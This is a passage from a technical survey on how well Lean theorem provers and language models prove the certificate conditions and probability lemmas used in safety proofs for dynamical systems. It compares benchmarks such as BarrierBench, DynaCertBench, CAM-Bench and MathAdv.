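The expression in square brackets is at least zero by hypothesis, and the other terms are squares and a positive number. Given the two squares as hints, `nlinarith` can finish the proof, as it did for the triangle. A related tactic, `positivity`, handles simpler conditions, such as x² + y⁴ + 1 > 0, where the form of the expression is enough to show that it is positive.

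Provers trained on competition problems already do this kind of algebra. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Numina and Kimi Team, 2025) prints its model's proof of part of a 1968 IMO problem, which no earlier public model had solved. One step needs t − t² ≤ 1/4, and the model proves it by giving `nlinarith` the square of t − 1/2. In its proof of a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model uses sin² x + cos² x = 1 to turn a trigonometric question into algebra. The same approach suits many certificates for pendulums and robot arms. For a pendulum with friction, θ̇ = y and ẏ = −sin θ − y, the energy y²/2 + 1 − cos θ changes at the rate y(−sin θ − y) + y sin θ, which simplifies to −y², so the energy never increases.

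Real certificates are messier than these examples. A solver's certificate may involve a dozen variables, ten-digit coefficients and an identity with hundreds of terms. Olympiad setters choose problems with short solutions, but a certificate need not have a neat trick behind it.

On the other hand, a certificate's inequality usually holds with some margin. The olympiad expression is zero for every equilateral triangle, so even a tiny rounding error in the identity could invalidate the proof. The spring's inequality has a margin of at least 37/60. With such a margin, an optimization program can search for suitable squares numerically, round the coefficients to fractions and still have a valid identity for Lean to check. For large polynomial conditions, such a program may well do better than a language model, even one that does well at olympiads.

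Certificates for random systems combine both kinds of work, as the tank's exp(9.5x²) did with its school algebra and its Gaussian integral.

### Sorting the six kinds of obligation

The table sorts the six kinds of obligation from most to least similar to competition problems. The order is a judgement based on the form of the statements, and only testing provers on such lemmas can confirm it.

| Obligation | Nearness | What resembles competition work | What does not |
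|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate conditions | Near, if polynomial or trigonometric | Inequalities in a few real variables | Many variables and awkward coefficients; integrals for random models |
| Numerical bounds | Near, if crude | Comparing powers, roots and exponentials | Tight bounds, which are mostly computation |
| Soundness theorem | Middle | Induction for discrete systems; limit arguments for differential equations | Martingale theory and Itô calculus |
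| A simpler model over-approximates a detailed one | Middle to far | Case analysis and inequalities between two states | Definitions peculiar to one project; distances between distributions |
| Bounds on a neural network | Far | Short algebra for each type of layer | Very long calculations for each network |
| The model is well defined | Far | Very little | Measurability, type classes and existence theorems |

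A lemma can be unlike any competition problem and still be easy to prove. Proving that the tank's rule defines a Markov kernel mostly requires combining library lemmas about measurable functions, and an agent that can search Mathlib and read error messages may do this quickly. Conversely, a twelve-variable inequality looks like an olympiad problem but could be too hard for every prover that solves olympiad problems.

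Provers' skill at competition problems could still save a lot of labour, because the lemmas most like those problems, the certificate conditions, are also the ones that must be proved again for every new system. If provers failed at the soundness theorems, human experts could prove those.

### What small open provers learned from

Much of the published evidence on automated proving comes from small models that anyone can download. Three widely used families are DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, whose small versions have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All three were trained largely on competition and school problems, and on data that larger models produced.

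Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe the training data of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* as "predominantly drawn from high-school level mathematics", mainly number theory and algebra. They used DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, to split hard theorems into smaller goals, which a 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove. When it proved all of a theorem's goals, they combined the pieces into a full proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They began training a 671-billion-parameter prover on a few hundred such examples, then improved it by trial and error, with Lean checking its proofs. They trained the small public version partly on the large one's output.

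Kimina-Prover's problems come from NuminaMath 1.5, a large collection of mathematics problems in ordinary language. The Numina and Kimi teams removed geometry and combinatorics problems, which are hard to translate automatically into Lean. They kept about 10,000 statements that people had checked and about 100,000 that a translation model had written, and repeated the checked ones until they made up half of the set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 20,000 worked examples of reasoning for olympiad-style problems. The teams then used proofs from the resulting 72-billion-parameter prover to train versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

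The teams also tried using material from Mathlib to improve the translation model, but it made the model worse. *Kimina-Prover Preview* suggests that Mathlib's content differs too much from competition problems, and that its statements rely on outside definitions that may confuse the model. The kernel lemma uses such definitions in nearly every line. The test covered only the model that writes statements, so it doesn't show that Mathlib data would harm a prover.

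For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues started with proofs by two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50,000 formal statements to train their translation model. Another general model, Qwen3-32B, wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed and harder versions of those it had solved. The instructions for harder versions suggest changing numbers, adding terms to an inequality, or replacing cos x with 1 − 2 sin²(x/2). Problems made this way are good practice for certificate conditions, but such changes to an inequality are unlikely to produce a question about filtrations.

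Leang and colleagues trained their newer provers on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, and their hardest problems derive from olympiads, American school contests and similar sources. A narrow choice of subjects can therefore pass from one generation of provers to the next.

Trial-and-error training makes this narrowness hard to correct. In Kimina-Prover's training, the model attempts each problem eight times and earns a reward only when Lean accepts the whole proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail about 92% of the time. Lin and colleagues leave out problems that their prover never solves during this stage, because it can't learn from them. A model that starts with no success on measure theory would therefore make no progress on it, even if the problem set included measure theory problems. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this by extracting unsolved goals from failed proofs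 and using them as easier problems. This method could also work for safety lemmas if someone supplied the initial statements.

The general models behind these provers were probably trained on parts of Mathlib, since it is public. But Mathlib changes quickly, and Ren's and Lin's teams tested their provers with Lean 4.9.0, a version from mid-2024. Mathlib did not yet contain the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, so a prover working only in that environment could not use the theorem to build the tank's histories.

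### The subjects in miniF2F and PutnamBench

miniF2F has 488 problems in two equal halves, one for development and one for testing. Ren and colleagues give the composition of the test half:

| Source | Problems |
|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 70 |
| MATH, number theory | 60 |
| AMC (American high-school contests) | 45 |
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME | 15 |
| Written for miniF2F, algebra | 18 |
| Written for miniF2F, number theory | 8 |
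| Written for miniF2F, induction | 8 |

Algebra and number theory problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 school competition problems, make up more than half of the miniF2F test. MATH also has a probability category, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), but miniF2F takes its MATH problems only from algebra and number theory. None of the categories covers differential equations. A few of the contest problems may involve probability, but at school level this usually means counting equally likely outcomes, which requires neither kernels nor conditional expectation.

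The miniF2F benchmark has few problems in geometry and combinatorics because its problems were meant to be expressible in several proof assistants. *MiniF2F* (2021) warns that this mix might skew the direction of research. Kimina-Prover's developers later dropped the same two subjects from their training problems.

PutnamBench is closer to the mathematics of safety proofs. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote the formal statements in *PutnamBench* by hand, starting with 640 theorems. The collection has since grown, and *Ax-Prover* (2025) counts 660 problems in Lean, listing their subjects as abstract algebra, analysis, number theory, geometry, linear algebra, combinatorics, probability and set theory. Differential equations are not a listed subject, though one may appear among the analysis problems. Competition probability questions also tend to concern dice, coins or random points,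 so a contestant can solve them with a clever count or a single integral.

ProverBench, which Ren and colleagues built to cover more subjects, has 325 problems, most of them from textbooks. Ninety are in calculus and 30 in real analysis, so it tests some of the background for barrier certificates, but it too has no category for differential equations. Only 10 are in probability, so even a perfect score on those would be little evidence that a prover can prove lemmas about Markov kernels.

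## Provers tested on Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Certificate conditions are the proof obligations most like competition algebra, and they now have their own benchmarks. BarrierBench (November 2025) tests whether a language model can propose barrier certificates that SMT solvers accept. DynaCertBench (October 2026) adds Lyapunov functions, and its companion system, LLM2Cert, uses Lean where the solvers fail. In both benchmarks the model has to find the certificate itself, so the scores combine skill at guessing a good function with skill at proving inequalities about it.

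### BarrierBench

Taheri and colleagues collected 100 systems with one to eight variables, some in continuous time and some in discrete time. In 68 of them, the model also has to design a controller. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. A program searches a database of solved systems for a similar one and shows its certificate to the model as an example, with a warning not to copy it.
2. The model proposes a function B and, if necessary, a controller.
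3. A quick test evaluates the conditions at 5,000 sampled states and discards B if any of them fails.
4. The SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and Yices check the conditions over the whole domain.
5. If they find a violation, it goes back to the model, which first adjusts the coefficients and later changes the form of B.

The model gets up to five fresh starts, with four refinements each. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems this way and ChatGPT-4o solved 46. With a single prompt and no loop, Claude solved 41 and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. Claude solved 49 of its 90 systems on the first attempt, which included a retrieved example if the database had one.

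Many of the systems are easier than they look. One sends the state (x, y) to (−0.01y, 0.01x), so each step shrinks it a hundredfold. The model's certificate was x² + y² − 0.5, and any constant from 0.4625 up to 0.5625 would have worked in place of 0.5. Many of the controlled systems have a separate, unlimited control input in every equation, so a controller can replace the difficult terms with simple ones that drive the state towards the origin. A sum of squares is then an obvious certificate.

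Cao, Song and colleagues (*LLM2Cert*, 2026) kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They rejected 54 because feedback cancelled the nonlinear terms or because the extra variables added nothing new. Another 14 repeated or closely resembled systems they already had. These similarities also make Claude's 90% hard to interpret, since a database of solved systems helps most when the next problem resembles one of them.

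Z3 and Yices cannot handle sines and exponentials, so the procedure sometimes replaces these functions with Taylor approximations. Near 0, cos x is close to 1 − x²/2, but at x = 3 this formula gives −3.5, while cos 3 is about −0.99. A solver's verdict on the approximate system therefore proves nothing about the original unless someone also bounds the error. Most of the ten systems that Claude failed to solve combine trigonometric and exponential terms.

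### How LLM2Cert works

LLM2Cert uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, both to propose certificates and to write Lean proofs. For each system, it has 40 minutes and at most five proposals:

1. The model proposes a certificate, and a controller if the system needs one.
2. A program derives the list of conditions that the certificate must meet and tests them on sampled states.
3. A router sends each condition either to SMT solvers, which have 30 seconds, or directly to Lean.
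4. If the solvers find a violation, it goes back to the model, which proposes a new certificate. If they reach no verdict, the condition goes to Lean.
5. In Lean, the model has 15 minutes and six rounds to write a proof and repair it using the compiler's errors. It cannot change the statement, and the program rejects `sorry` and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.
6. If a condition remains unproved, the diagnostics go back to the model for the next proposal.

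Cao and colleagues illustrate the loop with an extended version of a BarrierBench system:

ẋ = y + u, ẏ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v

The controls u and v must stay between −1 and 1. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed u = −x/(1 + x²), v = −y/(1 + y²) and B = x² + y² − 1, which Cao and colleagues write with the opposite sign. This gives four conditions:

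- The controls stay within their limits.
- B ≤ 0 on the starting disc.
- B > 0 on the unsafe disc.
- Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0.

The solver cvc5 settled the condition on the controls, and Z3 settled the two conditions on the discs. The last condition contains cos x, which Z3 and Yices do not support. Another solver, dReal, handles cosines but needs a finite range for every variable, and this problem allows the whole plane. That left cvc5, which reached its time limit. In Lean, the condition could read:

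```lean
theorem decreases_on_circle (x y : ℝ) (h : x^2 + y^2 = 1) :
    2*x*(y - x/(1 + x^2)) +
    2*y*(-(3/10)*x - (1/5)*(1 + Real.cos x)*y - (1/10)*x^3 - y/(1 + y^2)) < 0
```

The model's proof needs only school algebra:

1. On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so 2x²/(1 + x²) ≥ x², and likewise for y. The controls therefore lower Ḃ by at least x² + y² = 1.
2. Since cos x ≥ −1, the cosine term cannot raise Ḃ.
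3. The remaining terms equal (7/5 − x²/5)xy. This is at most 7/10, because |xy| ≤ 1/2 on the circle.
4. Hence Ḃ ≤ −1 + 7/10 = −3/10.

The model started with a correct proof idea but needed three attempts to write it in Lean. It first cited the lemma cos x ≥ −1 without the prefix `Real`, so Lean could not find it. A search of Mathlib returned a different lemma, cos x ≥ 1 − x²/2, which the model applied with the wrong syntax. Lean accepted the third attempt.

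This example understates what solvers can do. On the circle, x and y lie between −1 and 1, so an engineer could have given dReal those ranges. dReal could then probably have verified the condition, because it holds with a margin of 0.3, far more than dReal's tolerance of 0.001. A program that adds such ranges automatically might leave less to prove in Lean.

### Results on DynaCertBench

DynaCertBench has 105 problems. Cao and colleagues took 80 from earlier papers, a textbook and BarrierBench, made 11 by extending known systems, and wrote 14 new ones with five to ten variables. Besides safety and stability, the problems cover regions of attraction, where every starting state must converge to the equilibrium, and invariant sets, which the system must never leave.

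| Task | Verified | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 45 | 54 |
| Stability | 21 | 26 |
| Region of attraction | 8 | 12 |
| Invariant set | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 81 | 105 |

Of the 81 verified systems, 63 needed no feedback and 18 did. That is a much smaller share needing feedback than in BarrierBench, perhaps because GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4. LLM2Cert also verified eight of the ten systems on which BarrierBench's procedure had failed.

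LLM2Cert depends on both kinds of checker. It verified 57 systems with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Using both helps most on the new systems, where it verified eight of 14 with both checkers and one with either alone. This is probably because solvers check the easy conditions in seconds, which leaves Lean enough of the 40 minutes for the hard ones.

Having many variables does not by itself make these problems hard for a person. In one new system with eight variables, each variable decays at rate 3, and its rate of change also includes the next variable times a factor between −1 and 1. Let V be the sum of the squares. The decay contributes −6V to V̇, and the other terms contribute at most 2V because 2|ab| ≤ a² + b². So V̇ ≤ −4V, and the system is stable. The factors contain cosines and fractions, which a solver has to search through in eight dimensions, but a person can replace the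 factors with their bounds at the start of the proof.

Most of the 24 failed runs did not finish. Six produced no usable proposal in time, and in ten others a Lean call timed out or the shared deadline passed. One run ended because the service limited the number of requests. The model gave up on a proof in only one run. A larger budget might therefore raise the score, though in three of the runs a solver had also found a real violation of a condition.

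### Why a solver may answer "δ-sat"

Cao and colleagues also ran five existing tools on a total of 51 problems, testing each tool only on the problems it supports. Together the tools verified 19 problems by their own standards, but only 11 of these certificates passed a recheck under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 problems but missed two that the other tools had solved.

Four of the eight failed rechecks ended with dReal returning "δ-sat". To handle functions such as cosines, dReal allows a small error δ in every inequality. If it finds no violation even with this allowance, it returns "unsat", which proves the condition. If it finds a state that would violate the condition with the allowance, it returns "δ-sat", which neither proves nor disproves the condition.

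Lyapunov conditions often lead to this answer. For ẋ = −x and V = x², the derivative V̇ = −2x² is negative everywhere except at 0. But at x = 0.01 it equals −0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero at a tolerance of 0.001. A smaller tolerance would not help, because V̇ would still fall within it at states close enough to 0. In Lean, the proof that V̇ < 0 for all x ≠ 0 takes one line.

Many tools avoid the problem by excluding a small ball around the equilibrium, but then they prove something weaker. For example, if ẋ = 0.0001x − x³ and again V = x², the derivative of V is negative for |x| > 0.01, so the certificate passes if the tool ignores |x| < 0.02. Yet 0 is unstable, and every other state tends to 0.01 or −0.01. That may be good enough for an engineer, but it does not meet the definition of stability. DynaCertBench restores the excluded balls to the region where the conditions must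 be proved.

The other four failures came from SynNLF, a tool that searches for a sum-of-squares proof in floating-point arithmetic. Cao and colleagues count inconclusive results of either kind as failures, so some of the eight certificates may be correct.

### The division of labour between solvers and Lean

The 81 verified certificates had 296 conditions in total. Solvers settled 253 of them and Lean settled the other 43. Of those 43, the router sent 19 directly to Lean. Another 13 went to Lean after a solver timed out, eight after a solver returned "δ-sat", and three because they had no encoding that a solver could use.

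The router sent more conditions to Lean than necessary. In a separate analysis, Cao and colleagues tried the solvers first on every condition that had an encoding, which left only 26 for Lean. Of these, 20 were conditions on the dynamics, requiring that V or B decrease along trajectories or that no step lead out of the safe set. None of the 26 were checks that V is zero at the equilibrium or that the controls stay within their limits.

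The three conditions without an encoding were of a different kind. To prove that every state converges to the equilibrium, however far away it starts, V has to grow without limit in all directions. Violating this takes an infinite sequence of states, and a solver looks for a single bad state. DynaCertBench has an instructive example:

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² is a valid Lyapunov function, but no polynomial is. Starting from (1, s) with s > 1, the state reaches x = e^(s−1)/s by the time y has fallen to 1. For large s, a polynomial that grows in all directions would therefore increase from at most a power of s to a value exponential in s, but a Lyapunov function must decrease. Tools that search only for polynomials cannot solve this problem, whereas a language model can try a logarithm.

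To compare the checkers, Cao and colleagues fixed the 81 certificates and gave each checker 15 minutes per condition:

| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | All (81) | Mean time per verified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers alone | 41 | 18 | 59 | 4 seconds |
| Lean alone | 30 | 34 | 64 | 10 minutes |
| Both, with routing | 41 | 40 | 81 | 2 minutes |

Solvers have complete algorithms for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and these algorithms are fast on problems of this size. On other problems, extra time hardly helps the solvers, since 58 of their 59 successes came within 30 seconds per condition. Lean has no such algorithm, so the model has to find a proof, but the proof can use any fact about cosines or exponentials in Mathlib.

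The comparison covers only certificates that the combined system had already verified. The combined system therefore necessarily scores 81 of 81, and the checkers' separate scores of 59 and 64 out of 81 are higher than either would achieve on certificates in general.

Solvers already handle polynomial conditions, so an engineer should try one before a language model. This also limits the value of a model's skill at competition inequalities, since many of them are polynomial. The model is useful for inequalities that mix algebra with other functions.

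### Repairing failed proofs

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues took 26 conditions on which the model's first Lean proof had failed. They restarted from the same failed proofs with three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after each failure | Proofs repaired | Mean time per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 | 874 seconds |
| The compiler's full output | 17 of 26 | 491 seconds |
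| The type and place of the error, the remaining goal, and matching Mathlib lemmas | 21 of 26 | 407 seconds |

The model could evidently work out proofs of most of these conditions, but it made errors in Lean that it could not locate without help. Tests that give a prover many independent attempts but no error messages may therefore badly underestimate its ability to prove such lemmas.

The advantage of organized feedback over raw compiler output is less certain, because it amounts to four proofs in a single run. The sample also favours organized feedback, since all 26 conditions come from systems on which the main run had already repaired at least one proof using it.

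### What the guarantees depend on

The Lean kernel checked only a minority of this work. It checked no conditions for the 41 polynomial certificates or for 11 others, so 52 of the 81 guarantees rest entirely on solver verdicts for their certificate conditions. As with KeYmaera X, a solver bug could make one of these guarantees false. Anyone unwilling to trust the solvers has to rely on the run with Lean alone, which verified 60 of the 105 systems. At this budget, requiring the kernel to check everything therefore means verifying 21 fewer systems.

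Cao and colleagues did prove the soundness theorems in Lean. For continuous-time barriers, they use the strict condition on B = 0, which avoids the unsound variant found in earlier work. For discrete time, they require only that no step goes from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. This admits more certificates than BarrierBench's rule that no step may increase B.

Their theorems assume that each starting state has a unique trajectory for all future time. Mathlib lacks a general theorem that would guarantee this, so a complete proof for a particular system has to add it. The safety definition covers a trajectory only until it leaves the modelled region. In several problems that region is a box such as −2 ≤ x, y ≤ 2, so a trajectory could leave the box and re-enter it in an unsafe state without contradicting the theorem.

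The model also chose what it had to prove, and it could propose another certificate if a condition was too hard. It was instructed to write short formulas with exact fractions, use simple controllers, and note the bounds that the later proofs would need. This is a sensible way to design a new controller, but it is easier than verifying an existing one. A company that has trained a neural network to steer a vehicle cannot replace it with a simple formula such as −x/(1 + x²), and the network's certificate may have thousands of coefficients. No DynaCertBench system has more than ten variables, and a large neural network would add far more terms than any formula in the benchmark contains.

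### Stochastic certificates

All the systems in both benchmarks are deterministic. Cao and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work. Two searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no test of a language model or Lean prover on supermartingale conditions, but they did not cover the wider web.

The closest work found is *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), in which a language model writes barrier functions for keeping a car in its lane. The car followed the same path whichever function the model supplied, because the method works directly with probabilities and does not depend on the form of the barrier. The car's behaviour therefore provides little information about the quality of the model's functions.

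Optimization programs can already find stochastic certificates without a language model. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) present a toolbox for linear, polynomial and piecewise linear discrete-time systems with Gaussian noise. They test it on more than 30 cases, and it runs up to 10,000 times faster than its closest competitor. These cases could be the starting point for a benchmark in which the task is to prove the conditions in Lean.

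Such a benchmark would probably divide the work much as LLM2Cert does. For the tank with the certificate x², proving the formula for the certificate's expected value after one step leaves only a polynomial inequality, which a solver settles at once. Any polynomial certificate of a polynomial system with Gaussian noise also leaves only a polynomial inequality, because the expected value is again a polynomial. Lean would be used to evaluate the integral that gives the expected value and to prove that it is finite. Neither BarrierBench nor DynaCertBench contains a condition that involves such an integral.

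## Provers tested on applied and graduate mathematics

Soundness theorems and proofs that a model is well defined look more like graduate textbook exercises than like the inequalities in DynaCertBench. Between October 2025 and August 2026, five teams published tests of Lean provers on textbook mathematics. Several of the tests cover the probability and analysis that safety proofs use, though none is about safety.

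*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 778 Lean files with 1,000 statements to prove, drawn from textbook exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. A prover solves a file only if it proves every statement in it. The exercises often refer to definitions or equations elsewhere in the book, so a program looked up these references, and the references inside them, and added the missing context to each problem. A language model then compared the results with the originals, accepting 26.5% of 1,550 candidates at first and 54.3% after repairs.

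*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 problems from qualifying exams and advanced textbooks. The largest subjects are real analysis (56 problems), probability and stochastic analysis (34) and functional analysis (26). Six experienced Lean users wrote the statements. The set is private, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 problems in 13 subjects, and 298 of the problems have a Lean statement. Extra questions test whether a model can name the relevant theorem, find the answer without Lean, and prove a reworded version.

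*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBER, a benchmark with 50 problems each from optimization, convex analysis, numerical algebra and high-dimensional probability. Many of these problems require the model to construct an object before proving something about it. *Ax-Prover* introduces 134 problems in quantum theory and 100 in abstract algebra.

| Benchmark | Published | Budget per problem | Best score |
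|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-Prover, quantum theory | October 2025, revised May 2026 | One run, up to 200 model calls and 25 minutes | Ax-Prover with Claude Sonnet 4, 96% |
| AMBER | February 2026 | 16 attempts | DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 6% |
| FormalProofBench | March 2026 | 40 turns with search and a compiler | Claude Opus 4.5, 33.5% |
| CAM-Bench | May 2026 | 32 attempts | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 19.67% |
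| CAM-Bench, sample of 200 files | May 2026 | 8 hours | M2F, 71.5% |
| MathAdv | August 2026 | 32 attempts, then two rounds of correction | Goedel-Prover-V2, 21.9% |

The budgets differ at least as much as the subjects do, so these scores do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

### Scores in probability and analysis

AMBER has the lowest scores in probability. Three general models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two specialized provers (Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover) each solved one of the 25 easy probability problems and none of the 25 hard ones. No model solved a hard problem in any subject. The best result was in convex analysis, where DeepSeek solved 5 of 26 easy problems.

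MathAdv has separate scores for 16 systems. The table gives the percentage of problems each one proved in Lean, with the number of problems in brackets:

| System | Probability (54) | Real analysis (31) | Functional analysis (25) | Fourier analysis (31) | Complex analysis (15) | Calculus (26) | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 20.4 | 35.5 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
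| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tree search | 13.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, RL | 11.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 11.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 11.2 |
| MA-LoT with Goedel-Prover | 11.1 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
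| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 11.1 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 26.7 | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| MA-LoT with DeepSeek-Prover | 9.3 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus | 9.3 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, SFT | 9.3 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
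| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| OpenGauss with GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved the most probability problems, but only 11 of 54 (about 20%), compared with 70% in number theory and 65% in linear algebra. Its training on competition problems may explain the gap. All 16 systems scored close to zero in functional analysis, which is needed for world models with infinite-dimensional states. Thirteen of them solved exactly one problem, quite possibly the same one.

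These figures are rough. *MathAdv* lists 38 probability problems in its main text, but its detailed scores cover 54. The scores may include the 16 reworded probability problems, which would explain the difference. For MA-LoT and DeepSeek-R1, the overall scores in the main text are about three percentage points lower than those in the table.

FormalProofBench has many relevant problems, but Ravi and colleagues report only an overall score for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 67 of the 200 problems (33.5%), which could include all or none of the 34 in probability and stochastic analysis. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 18%, GPT-5 17% and GPT-5.2 13.5%.

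One of their sample problems is close to a step in the tank proof. A function μ assigns a non-negative number to every event and is additive for two disjoint events. Whenever a sequence of events shrinks to the empty set, their values tend to zero. The task is to prove that μ is additive for infinite sequences of disjoint events too:

1. Let A₀, A₁, … be disjoint events, and let Bₙ be the union of all of them from Aₙ onwards.
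2. By ordinary additivity, the value of the whole union is μ(A₀) + … + μ(Aₙ₋₁) + μ(Bₙ).
3. Each point lies in at most one of the events, so the sets Bₙ shrink to the empty set and μ(Bₙ) tends to zero.

Constructing infinite histories for the tank depends on the same condition, that no probability disappears in the limit. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both found this argument, but Lean accepted only Claude's proof. Gemini applied lemmas about distances between ordinary real numbers to non-negative real numbers, which have a separate type in Lean.

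### Knowing the theorem and proving it in Lean

On CAM-Bench, five general models correctly solved 70% to 84% of the problems in natural language on the first attempt, but solved only 2.25% to 19.67% of the files in Lean with up to 32 attempts. A language model graded the natural-language solutions and may have missed errors, which could account for part of the gap. Missed errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap, since M2F later proved 71.5% of a random sample in Lean.

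A CAM-Bench exercise shows what Lean adds to a short argument. Let a₁ ≥ … ≥ aₙ > 0 with n ≥ 2, and let x₁, …, xₙ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. Write P for the sum of the terms aᵢxᵢ and Q for the sum of the terms xᵢ/aᵢ. The task is to show that −log P − log Q is smallest when x₁ and xₙ are both 1/2. A proof on paper takes three steps:

1. For every i, (a₁ − aᵢ)(aᵢ − aₙ) ≥ 0. Dividing by aᵢ gives aᵢ + a₁aₙ/aᵢ ≤ a₁ + aₙ.
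2. Averaging over i with the weights xᵢ gives P + a₁aₙQ ≤ a₁ + aₙ.
3. The left side is at least 2√(a₁aₙPQ), so PQ ≤ (a₁ + aₙ)²/(4a₁aₙ). The weights 1/2 and 1/2 attain this bound.

In Lean, the prover also has to show that the first and last indices differ, evaluate a sum in which all but two terms are zero, and prove that P and Q are positive before using the logarithm. The exercise requires a separate statement of its optimality conditions. If both statements are in one file, a prover that fails to prove the second gets no credit for the first.

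Yuan and colleagues measured knowledge separately with multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 picked the most useful theorem or idea for 83% of all problems and 73% of those in probability. It correctly answered 64% of the problems with a numerical or symbolic answer. In Lean, it proved 10.6% of all problems and 7.4% of those in probability.

One of their probability problems concerns a random walk that moves up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise, where p is not 1/2. The task is to derive a formula for the expected time τ until the walk first reaches level a, below its start, or level b, above it. If Sₙ is the position after n steps, the process Sₙ − (2p − 1)n neither rises nor falls on average, so by the optional stopping theorem the expected value of τ is that of S_τ divided by 2p − 1. A second such process gives the probabilities of ending at a and at b.

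Mathlib's optional stopping theorem requires a bounded stopping time, and τ is unbounded. A model that chooses this theorem therefore still has to apply it to min(τ, N) and then justify letting N tend to infinity. It also has to prove that τ has finite expected value. Certificates for reaching a target lead to the same kind of argument.

Goedel-Prover-SFT, a specialized prover, proved as many problems in Lean as GPT-5.4 but answered only 21% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with five options. Hints based on those questions helped DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but made two versions of Goedel-Prover worse. A general model is therefore probably the better choice for an engineer who has a proof sketch for a safety lemma.

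### The effect of feedback and time

The largest improvement on CAM-Bench came from an agentic loop. GPT-5.4 solved 11.70% of the files in the 32-attempt test and 44.00% when it could search Mathlib, test proof fragments and revise them over 40 turns. The loop used about 1.96 million tokens per problem, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million in the 32-attempt test.

This comparison is hard to interpret, partly because Long and colleagues describe the 32 attempts as independent in one place and elsewhere as rounds of repair in which the model receives Lean's error messages. If they were rounds of repair, feedback alone cannot explain the gain, and the extra tokens and tools must account for much of it. The agentic run also probably covered only a sample of the 778 files, since no whole number of them gives the reported 44.00% (342 would be 43.96% and 343 would be 44.09%).

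MathAdv includes a more controlled comparison, which found a smaller effect. Yuan and colleagues fixed the total number of proofs a model could write, then let it use some of them to repair earlier failures over up to three turns. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 9.06% to 13.75%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%. GPT-5.4 improved from 3.7% to 9.3% in probability (from two problems to five) and from 9.7% to 19.4% in real analysis. DeepSeek did not improve in probability. The error messages mostly helped the models fix local mistakes, after which proofs tended to fail because the argument was incomplete.

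Long and colleagues also tested Aristotle and M2F, two systems built for long proofs, on 200 randomly chosen files, with up to eight hours per file. Aristotle is a hosted agent from the company Harmonic, and M2F can also formalize whole texts. A solution counted only if it compiled locally and left the original statements and definitions unchanged.

| Time limit | Files solved by M2F | Files solved by Aristotle |
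|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 102 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 119 | 72 |
| 2 hours | 134 | 98 |
| 4 hours | 142 | 116 |
| 8 hours | 143 | 125 |

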